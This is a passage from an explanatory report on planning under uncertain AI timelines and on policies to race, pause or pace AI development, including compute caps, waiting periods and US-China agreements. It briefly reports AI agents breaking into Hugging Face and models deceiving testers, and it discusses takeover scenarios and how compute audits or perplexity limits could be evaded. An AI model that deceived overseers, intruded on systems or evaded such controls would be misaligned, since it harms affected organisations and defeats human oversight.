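The answer is different for someone who found the evidence of November 2026 convincing. If the chance of an arrival within five years is 60%, the book keeps only 40% of its value and has to be 2.5 times as good as the quick project. That rules out many books but not all, since Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best.

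### Dividing effort between short and long timelines

An organisation with a fixed budget can turn these arguments into a rough calculation. Suppose short timelines have a probability of 0.3 and a leverage of 2, while long ones have a probability of 0.7 and a leverage of 1. Multiplying probability by leverage gives a weight of 0.6 for short timelines and 0.7 for long ones.

If every extra dollar did as much good as the last, the whole budget should go to long timelines, because their weight is 0.7 and the weight of short timelines is 0.6. If the leverage of short timelines rose from 2 to 2.4, their weight would rise to 0.72, and the whole budget should switch to them. A real organisation would be foolish to move its whole budget because of such a small change in a guess.

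But the best projects usually get money first, so returns diminish. A common assumption is that they are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good. If *s* is the share spent on short timelines, the total is

0.6 × ln(*s*) + 0.7 × ln(1 − *s*).

This is highest when the last dollar spent on each side does equal good, which means 0.6/*s* = 0.7/(1 − *s*), so *s* = 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. Short timelines therefore get nearly half the budget even though they have less than a third of the probability. The table shows the best share for other inputs, keeping the leverage of long timelines at 1.

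| Probability of short timelines | Leverage 0.5 | Leverage 1 | Leverage 2 | Leverage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 30% | 18% | 30% | 46% | 63% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 70% | 54% | 70% | 82% | 90% |

A funder who can't spend money well at short notice might belong in the first column, and an experienced safety researcher in the third or fourth. So two people with the same forecast can be right to make very different plans.

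The leverage of 2 may also be too high if it counts only the reduction in takeover risk. Dividing it by Mia's ratio of 1.29 or Will's ratio of 1.54, to account for the better future after a 2035 arrival, lowers the best share from 46% to 40% or 36%, respectively.

The commenter's claim that short-timeline work stays useful later has a much bigger effect. Suppose that if AI arrives late, an hour of work on short timelines is worth half an hour of work on long ones. The best share of effort to spend on short timelines rises to 92%. If the hour instead does enough harm to cancel a fifth of an hour of long-timeline work, perhaps by using up public trust, the share falls to 38%. People who disagree about how to divide their effort should probably spend less time arguing about dates and more time asking how useful their work would be if their predicted date were wrong.

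The logarithm also creates a bias towards spreading effort, because it makes the first dollar on either side enormously valuable. That is reasonable for a whole field, which should cover both possibilities, but less so for one person, who usually does better by specialising.

What that person should specialise in depends on what everyone else is doing. If 70 of 100 researchers already work on short timelines, the next researcher would, with the original weights of 0.6 and 0.7, do about 2.7 times as much good working on long timelines as on short ones.

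### Degrees and careers

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, Benjamin Todd said that someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He also said that each person's help becomes less valuable as more people take up the problem. He concluded that most people should plan for a date somewhat later than the shortest forecast, and that young people should plan for a later date than those who are already established.

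Suppose a graduate would be 10 times as useful in ten years, but leverage will have halved by then. Waiting would make the graduate five times as useful if there is still time, so it is the better choice if the chance of having that time is above 20%. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave a 24% chance of arrival after January 2037, just above that threshold. His later forecasts are much shorter and may put the chance below 20%. Ord's forecast has a median of 2038, which makes waiting clearly better.

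The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) discusses the same problem in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, addressed to his doctoral students at MIT. He considers three cases: AI may come to do all intellectual work better than people, it may become excellent at some tasks but stay weak at others, or it may level off a little above its present ability. He thinks students should give the first case little weight when deciding what to learn, because no skill will be useful in it. In the other two cases, students need to use AI well, check its work, and know which problems applied researchers actually have.

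This is good advice on what to study, but it doesn't settle whether to study at all. Andrews assumes his students want to finish, and mentions that some people respond to the first case by trying to earn as much as possible now. Jad Tarifi, a former Google executive, goes further and says that people who begin a PhD will be "throwing away" years of their lives because AI will catch up before they graduate (Fore, 2025, *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*).

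Tarifi's argument is much stronger against starting a long degree than against finishing one. Under the two constant-chance forecasts compared at the start of this report, the chance of finishing before AI arrives is:

| | 25% chance of arrival within two years | Median of two years |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the degree left | 87% | 71% |
| Five years left | 49% | 18% |

Even on the shorter forecast, a student with a year left will probably graduate in time. Someone about to start a five-year degree probably won't, and needs a reason to value the years themselves, such as a salary, useful research along the way or enjoying the subject. In many professions the degree would also keep some value after AI could do the work, because adoption takes time.

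Todd advises people choosing skills to start from what is valuable today and then adjust. In Qureshi's summary of the interview, Todd gives the example of a student who could become a consultant but is considering plumbing. White-collar jobs still pay so much more that plumbers' pay could take a long time to overtake them, so the student should probably look for the parts of office work that AI finds hardest, such as managing people. Todd thinks the case for a trade is stronger for someone who was undecided anyway.

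### Savings and children

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that fraction of what they would normally save. Someone who would normally save 20% of their income, and who sees a 40% chance of retiring before transformative AI arrives, would save 8%.

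The rule depends on savings being worthless once transformative AI arrives. That is plausible if everyone is dead or rich, but a person who fears unemployment in 2029 could follow the rule, lose their job that year, and run out of money.

Pausing contributions briefly does limited damage. If someone who normally saves $10,000 a year stops for two years and the deadline passes, they can catch up by saving about $2,700 more a year for the next ten years, assuming a 5% return. Spending existing savings could take much longer to make up for, especially for someone close to retirement.

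Mowshowitz (2023) advised people worried about AI to live a normal life and avoid drastic changes that can't be undone. Saving for retirement, pursuing a career and having children keep their value across many possible futures, and ordinary life also preserves friendships and professional connections. He wrote this when timelines were longer, but the reasoning still applies to anyone who sees a substantial chance of a normal 2035.

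Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, takes short AI timelines into account at work but mostly ignores them at home. In *Personal AI Planning*, he expects that serious changes could come in two to five years. This matters for his work because AI could help someone design a pathogen before a good detection system exists. At home, he saves for retirement, books dance performances a year or more ahead, and used historical prices when deciding whether to buy solar panels. He admits that this makes no sense from one perspective.

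It makes more sense to consider each choice separately. Moving quickly on pathogen detection helps whether AI arrives early or late. Someone who stops saving for retirement benefits only if AI arrives early, and even then gains only a few years of extra spending.

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise writes that the usual path from school to college to a career may well change a lot in her children's lifetimes, but she doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who fails to prepare them for a fairly normal future. She notes that history is full of groups who wrongly believed the world was about to end or be transformed. If AI changes everything, children lose little by having learned to read, cook and get on with people, but neglecting their schooling because of a mistaken forecast could harm them a great deal.

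The decision to have children at all is harder, because people can't use probabilities to decide how to weigh a child's possible suffering against a life that may be happy. Waiting two years, until a 2028 deadline has passed, usually makes little difference to whether a couple aged 25 can have children, but a couple aged 40 may lose the chance.

### Research projects and institutions

A long research project isn't necessarily wasted if AI arrives before it ends. Nesov (2025) takes this position in the title of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. One reason to agree is that automated researchers could continue a project that people began. A clear statement of the problem and a record of what failed might be very useful to whoever directs those systems. A half-finished experiment that only one scientist understands would be much less useful, so a researcher with a short timeline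 has good reason to write up their work as they go.

Forethought lists several efforts that suit longer timelines, including outreach to students, support for junior politicians who may later reach senior office, and building a strong AI safety community in China. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing methods are most valuable if AI comes soon.

Forethought also warns that people can't always leave long-timeline work until later. In 2009, Ord helped to found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. It has taken 17 years to grow to more than 10,000 members. If an organisation is needed by 2037 and takes ten years to become useful, somebody has to start it now, while others prepare for 2027.

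Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sorted government policies in a similar way in *What if the timelines are correct?* (Clark, 2025). He listed "no regret" actions that help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040, such as independent testing organisations, better monitoring of the economy and more secure AI companies. He doubted that these would be enough if AI arrived in 2026 or 2027. He also considered stronger measures, including extreme security inside the companies and compulsory testing by outsiders before release, but feared they would slow progress and provoke a backlash if the short timelines were wrong.

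Clark's company would bear much of that cost, so he unsurprisingly counts it as a reason for regret. Someone who thinks AI companies should slow down anyway would put compulsory testing on the "no regret" list. A government that is unsure could pass a strict rule that expires unless legislators renew it.

### Choices that people can undo

Suppose an action brings a benefit *b* if AI arrives early and a loss *c* if it doesn't. The action is worth taking when the chance of an early arrival is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). With a benefit of 5 and a loss of 1, the chance has to be above 17%. If the action can't be undone and the loss is 20, with the same benefit, the chance has to be above 80%. A person who gives short timelines a 30% chance should therefore take the first action and refuse the second.

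Many choices come in a version that is cheap to undo and one that isn't.

| Area | Easier to undo | Harder to undo | Cost of the harder choice if the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Take a year's leave | Give up the place | Years of study without a qualification |
| Savings | Pause contributions | Spend what is already there | Little protection against losing a job |
| Family | Wait a few months before deciding | Wait until it is too late | No children, or fewer than the couple wanted |
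| Research | Set a project aside with good notes | Disband the team | Years to rebuild it |
| Institutions | Pass a rule that expires | Close a programme that trains experts | A shortage of experts in the 2030s |

The left-hand choices have drawbacks. A student on leave may never go back, and a paused project may lose its funding. These choices also help less if AI does arrive early, since a year's leave gives less time for urgent work than leaving for good.

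Carrying on as usual can also have irreversible consequences. If the point of no return comes in 2028, a government that ignored the possibility will have lost its chance to prepare. This is a good reason for officials and AI researchers to make sacrifices that would be unreasonable for most people. A nurse who gives up a pension, for example, does almost nothing to make AI safer.

### After a missed deadline

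Warning the public is the hardest choice to undo. In March 2025, Clark worried about sounding like Chicken Little, who claimed the sky was falling. If a dramatic warning about AI doesn't come true, people may pay less attention to the next one.

In ten studies with 5,342 people, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024, *Crying wolf*) found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happened. If people warned only when disaster was likely, they would protect their reputations, but nobody would hear about a 10% chance of catastrophe.

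Research on other hazards suggests that one missed date needn't ruin a forecaster's credibility. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing from University College London, reports that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was a false alarm. Repeated false alarms do more harm. So a forecaster who misses a date should explain the error promptly, and one who has missed several will have more trouble getting people to respond.

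It also helps to give a probability. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which false alarms made people trust weather warnings less and make worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast increased compliance with the advice more than reducing the number of false alarms did. The participants faced the same kind of decision repeatedly and could learn what a probability meant. People can't get that practice with superintelligence, so the result may not carry over.

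Listeners may also ignore the probability in a warning. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and decide that the boy was wrong. But if his 5% is accurate every time, there is a 49% chance that his first 14 warnings will all pass without a wolf.

The scenario *AI 2027* now faces this difficulty. Ord expects some people to dismiss its authors if 2027 passes quietly, because many news reports treated an illustration as a firm prediction. A commenter on his essay asked why they had chosen that year when their own medians were later. One author replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The commenter thought a later date would have kept the scenario relevant for longer, which is probably true, but a warning about 2030 might also have persuaded fewer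 people to act in 2025.

For a general audience, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is less memorable than a single year, but it would still be credible if 2028 passed without transformative AI.

### When a new forecast should change a plan

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people spend far too much time on timelines. She argues that a plan that changes with every small shift in the forecasts was probably too fragile. She has seen people abandon projects that would have had their greatest effect in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. They forget that such projects can still do some good in 2027.

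The allocation example supports her about small changes. If the probability of short timelines rises from 30% to 35%, the best share of the budget for them rises from 46% to 52%. An organisation that stayed at 46% would lose the equivalent of less than 1% of its budget. Months of replanning could easily use up more of the budget than that.

Large changes in the probability matter more. If it doubles to 60%, the best share rises to 75%, and staying at 46% is as bad as wasting about 16% of the budget. The forecasts of November 2026 changed some people's estimates by roughly that much, and those people had good reason to reconsider.

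Elmore's own plan is to campaign for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. She says this plan makes sense on almost any timeline, so she has less use for forecasts than someone choosing between a one-year and a ten-year project. A critic replied that better forecasts have also helped persuade officials who would otherwise be busy with other problems.

Mowshowitz proposes a test that doesn't require an exact date. A plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A student could pass by choosing a thesis that produces something useful every year, and a charity by spending heavily now while keeping enough to operate in 2032.

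Taken literally, the first half would rule out Ord's book and every training programme that takes five years. It works better as a test of all of a field's or government's plans together. One group can prepare for 2027 and another for 2040, even though neither plan would pass alone. A household is less able to specialise, because the same people have to live through whichever future comes.

Humanity would also find the early half of the test much harder to pass than a student or a charity would. Mowshowitz says he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

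## Is it better to win the race, slow it or prepare for its results?

Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 could want the most careful developer to build it first, everyone to slow down, or governments, hospitals and power companies to prepare for it. The choice between these policies depends on other beliefs as well as the forecast.

| Policy | What a supporter has to believe besides the forecast | What happens if that is false |
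|---|---|---|
| Win | The likely winner is more careful than its rivals and will use its lead well | The same danger arrives sooner |
| Slow | Extra time makes AI safer, and rivals can check on one another | The most careful developers fall behind |
| Prepare | Society can contain the harm, at least at first | Defences built for today's AI fail against a much stronger one |

Many people want a mixture. Dario Amodei, for example, wants to slow AI down and keep the United States ahead.

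### The case for getting there first

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A dictator with superintelligence would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, so the usual ways dictatorships fall might stop working.

Whether this justifies racing depends on how bad a permanent dictatorship would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing carries a 20% chance of extinction, while slowing down carries a 10% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of permanent dictatorship. If the dictatorship is half as bad as extinction, slowing down is as bad as a 17.5% chance of extinction (10 + 7.5), so it is better than racing. If the dictatorship is just as bad as extinction, slowing down is as bad as a 25% chance of extinction,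 and racing is better.

That comparison assumes that an American victory carries no risk of dictatorship. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), warns that even if the winning company's AIs obey the company, a tiny group or a single person would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

Delay also leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lose 30 million lives. But cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation, even counting only people alive today. So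 a year's delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would never end. On this view, recent progress depends on enormous investment, and investors who lose confidence may not come back, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" of many years. This is a better argument against stopping all AI work than against limiting research while companies go on selling their products.

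### Would a leader use its lead for safety?

Supporters of racing often say that a careful leader could slow down near the end and use its lead to work on safety. Larsen, Dean and colleagues expect the winner to have only a small lead, and don't expect it to slow down unless its rivals do too.

A company can pause without falling behind only for as long as its lead over its nearest rival, which is probably another American company. If Anthropic were eight months ahead of China but one month ahead of OpenAI, it could pause for one month before OpenAI caught up. To pause for the other seven without falling behind, it would need a rule that also bound OpenAI. So even a policy of beating China carefully requires a way to slow American companies down together.

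In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the more useful American lead is in computing power. He puts it at about nine to one over China, more than the five to one in Epoch AI's partial survey of 2025. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two were equally capable. The company could therefore match its rival's research with about 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

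That shows a leader could be careful, but the evidence on whether it would is mixed. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up, and sometimes doesn't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal.

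The delays Anthropic and OpenAI have announced add up to weeks. The argument for racing depends on the winner delaying for months when its lead is most valuable, and no company has yet done anything like that.

### Calls to slow down

In November 2026 Paul Christiano called on AI companies to pause progress on algorithms, the methods that make AI training more effective, until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants the pause to last until alignment is ready too.

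He stresses security because it determines whether a company can stop later. Suppose a company finds in June that its newest model is deceiving its testers. It can stop and investigate if its secrets are safe, but if a foreign rival has already copied its methods, stopping lets the rival go ahead with the same dangerous system. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, so a company may well need to stop.

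The AI Futures Project also wants a pause as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), it says the pause should buy time and show China that the United States is serious, so that the two can negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, the project says American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing, while the United States tries to slow China down.

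Amodei wants to pace AI development without pausing it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying AI models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology with bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

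Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how much time people need. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may improve safety practices, but it doesn't limit how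 fast the companies develop AI.

### How a limit on research computing would work

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. This includes training stronger models, testing new algorithms, preparing data and running the AI agents that help. The company could keep all its chips, but would have to use more of them for customers, safety research and monitoring. Their illustration looks like this:

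| Use of computing power | Without the limit | With a limit of about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what data it used. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them.

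In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each report should also describe about 30 randomly drawn projects that the company says do not make AI more capable, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If 5% of the computing power in this group actually went into making AI more capable, 30 draws would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of including at least one mislabelled project. If the true share were 1%, one report would have only a 26% chance of including one, but six reports, covering three months, would have an 84% chance.

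The auditor would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled, which can be hard because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions better, can make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count work towards the limit if it has any benefit for capabilities. This closes an obvious loophole but also restricts some safety research.

A company could also cheat by doing the forbidden work on chips the auditor doesn't know about. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this would defeat almost any scheme for slowing AI, including a ban on large training runs. Auditors therefore need a full inventory of each company's chips as well as its logs.

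Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough for companies with a strong reason to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% limit allows. They want companies to publish the figures first under California's existing AI safety law and later in financial reports, where a false statement could bring serious legal penalties.

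The limit would have no fixed end date. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to agree on a more durable replacement. The weakness is that companies wouldn't know when the limit would end if the negotiations dragged on.

### How much time different measures would buy

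Amodei's main proposal for slowing recursive self-improvement is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly better model to improve its successors. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small version of this. Lifland estimates the delays that these measures would cause:

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
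|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

By comparison, he estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is so short because research continues in the meantime. When the run starts, it uses six weeks' worth of better methods and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland calls this build-up of unused progress a "software overhang", and warns that rivals could steal it before the company uses it. A waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies to each new model.

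These estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, which had not predicted the acceleration METR found, so they are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland suggests that the best policy, ignoring politics, would combine a limit on research computing, which works immediately, with a waiting period, which has longer-lasting effects.

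OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Companies would promise not to go below a common score until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

But a company could keep its model's perplexity high without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its high perplexity would make it look weak. They still think the limit would be useful alongside other measures.

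### Agreements with China

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They make all AI research public, and companies in several countries advance slowly together. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call this Plan A, and they offer it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Even this slowdown would change life very quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Publishing all the research would make secret projects less worthwhile, because nobody could gain much from keeping ahead. Publication would also help anyone outside the agreement who had enough chips, so the plan depends on knowing where the chips are.

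A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban new training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many calculations as the ban would allow. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips at first, and would also rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Countries that refused to cooperate could face sanctions and visa bans. The agreement would also restrict some research on algorithms, since better methods would let developers build more dangerous AI without exceeding the limit.

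Such agreements don't require the U.S. and China to trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and brakes that both sides can enforce. Each government needs only enough confidence that the other is also constrained. That is still a lot to ask when neither has said publicly who will staff their new AI alert channel.

### Congress and the courts

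Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover systems people already use.

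The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto what they pass. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the new Congress. That would be closer to what Amodei wants, although his waiting period would slow the process without banning all of it.

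Public Citizen and other nonprofits went to court instead. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders. The case is a few weeks old, so a final ruling is probably a long way off. If the warnings help the plaintiffs, other executives may become less willing to speak openly about danger.

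### Preparing whatever the date

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AI will transform society suddenly, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. One of their examples is email fraud. An AI model asked to write a persuasive message often can't distinguish a salesperson from a criminal, but an email filter can check the sender, links and recipient. So defences near the possible victim can work even when safeguards inside the model fail.

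Some people worry that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, because one failure or one corrupt owner could affect everyone. Many organisations could defend themselves if they had good AI.

The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument, since Hugging Face itself contained the intrusion. Parrack reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. Better network security would have helped those organisations whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, and it also protects them from human criminals.

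Useful public institutions include agencies that can test AI models, a place to report incidents, and benefit systems that can support many people if they lose their jobs at once. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents, and he wants licensed outsiders or government agencies to test the models. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do inside banks. Governments would need the information from these assessments and reports whether they decided to race or pause.

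Existing law can help too. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with new safety rules, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws. But a court can only award damages after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

Preparation may not work against a very fast change. If AI can find a flaw in hospital software within an hour but the hospital takes 30 days to install the repair, attackers have a month to exploit the flaw. Christiano's worst case begins with AI agents taking over the company that built them, and a hospital's defences wouldn't prevent that. Resilience is a strong policy for today's AI and for a slow transition, but a weak substitute for control of a superintelligence. Since most preparations take years, people who want resilience also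 have a reason to support pacing.

### Would restraint hand China the lead?

If the United States slows down alone, China may catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse methods to steal. This is a good reply only while China is behind. Once China has caught up, its companies would have to make their own discoveries anyway, and could make them faster than the Americans.

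Parrack adds that a country with more chips can also run more copies of its AI. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left for running AI and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. The extra copies could work in the economy or defend against attacks. The advantage would shrink if export controls failed or China pooled its chips more effectively.

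Racing also causes delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace that avoided such failures might lose little time overall. That could justify a modest slowdown, but not one lasting the many years that the AI Futures Project thinks people need.

### Is it too early to pause?

Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. The subtitle of his November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo probably gives his reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A public that sees no danger may soon demand that development resume and then be unwilling to support a second pause.

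A later pause could also achieve more. Suppose the public will accept only one year of delay in total, and safety researchers would be three times as productive with the better AI tools available later. A year-long pause later would then be worth three years of work at today's pace. But if there is a 70% chance that the later pause never happens, because AI has escaped control or a rival has stolen it, its expected value falls to 0.9 years, and pausing now is better. If that chance is 50%, the expected value is 1.5 years, and waiting is better on this simple measure.

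Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks waiting for agreement is a mistake (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, a number that reflects basic disagreements and that he doesn't claim is precise. He expects those disagreements to last until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

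His argument is strongest if the dangerous stage could begin with little warning. If several more incidents that are frightening but limited will come first, Erdil's preference for waiting is more reasonable, because each incident could increase public support.

### Inspectors can miss things, and governments can keep their powers

An agreement with weak verification can be worse than none if only one side obeys it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

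Small AI projects are easier to hide than large ones. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for a month at 40% of their top speed, could complete 10^24 calculations. They would use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes, which is easy to miss among a country's factories. A project with a million chips would be much harder to hide. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on the largest projects well before they could enforce a strict global ban. A small violation also matters less if the cheater is still far behind the most advanced projects.

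Powers that governments take in an emergency can be hard to remove. American presidents have kept renewing the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. An expiry date helps only if legislators let the power expire. The 2001 Patriot Act set one surveillance power to end in 2005, but Congress kept extending it until 2020. A government that could block any AI model might also use that power against companies that criticised it.

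Amodei wants a well-defined process for such decisions so that officials can't act secretly or arbitrarily. Lifland supports giving governments the power but doubts that they can avoid disputed judgements, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. Judges could review those judgements, and legislators could allow the power to be used only on a few very large developers. An automatic end date would protect against abuse, but it could lift restrictions just as AI became more dangerous.

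Katja Grace, who led the large surveys of AI researchers, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people worry too much about stopping AI for too long. She compares them to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people will want to restart it. That is a good answer to the fear of a permanent pause, but not to the fear of abuse, since a government could allow AI research again and still keep the powers it gained to enforce the pause.

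### What Kokotajlo and Erdil agree on

Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Erdil, who gives a fast intelligence explosion less than half the probability that Kokotajlo does, doesn't want a pause yet. But Patel, who hosted their debate, found that they agreed on more than he expected. Kokotajlo and Erdil both want society to have a workable plan, and both think the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

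Two people could disagree about a pause and still support some of the same measures. As an invented example, suppose one puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 20% and the other at 50%. Suppose also that a pause would lose 1 unit of value but prevent a loss of 4 if an explosion is coming. Its expected benefit is 0.8 at 20% and 2 at 50%, so only the second person should want it. Now suppose that an auditing system would lose 0.1 units but prevent a loss of 2 if an explosion is coming, by making a later pause possible. Its expected benefit is 0.4 at 20% and 1 at 50%, so both people should want it.

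Their other main disagreement is about how AIs will treat people once AIs greatly outnumber and outthink us, and whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of current AIs is good evidence of that. Someone who finds this behaviour reassuring has less reason to pause, even with a short timeline. But if they think stronger AIs will behave worse, they could want a treaty well before 2040 even if they don't expect full automation until then.

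Their shared advice on China is harder to reconcile with Amodei's plan. He wants to negotiate with Beijing about safety and also restrict its access to chips. The restrictions preserve the lead that would let the United States slow down without falling behind, but they may also convince China that the United States wants a pause only while it is ahead. American negotiators could offer to relax some restrictions in return for inspections, but they would then give up part of the lead before knowing whether the inspections worked.
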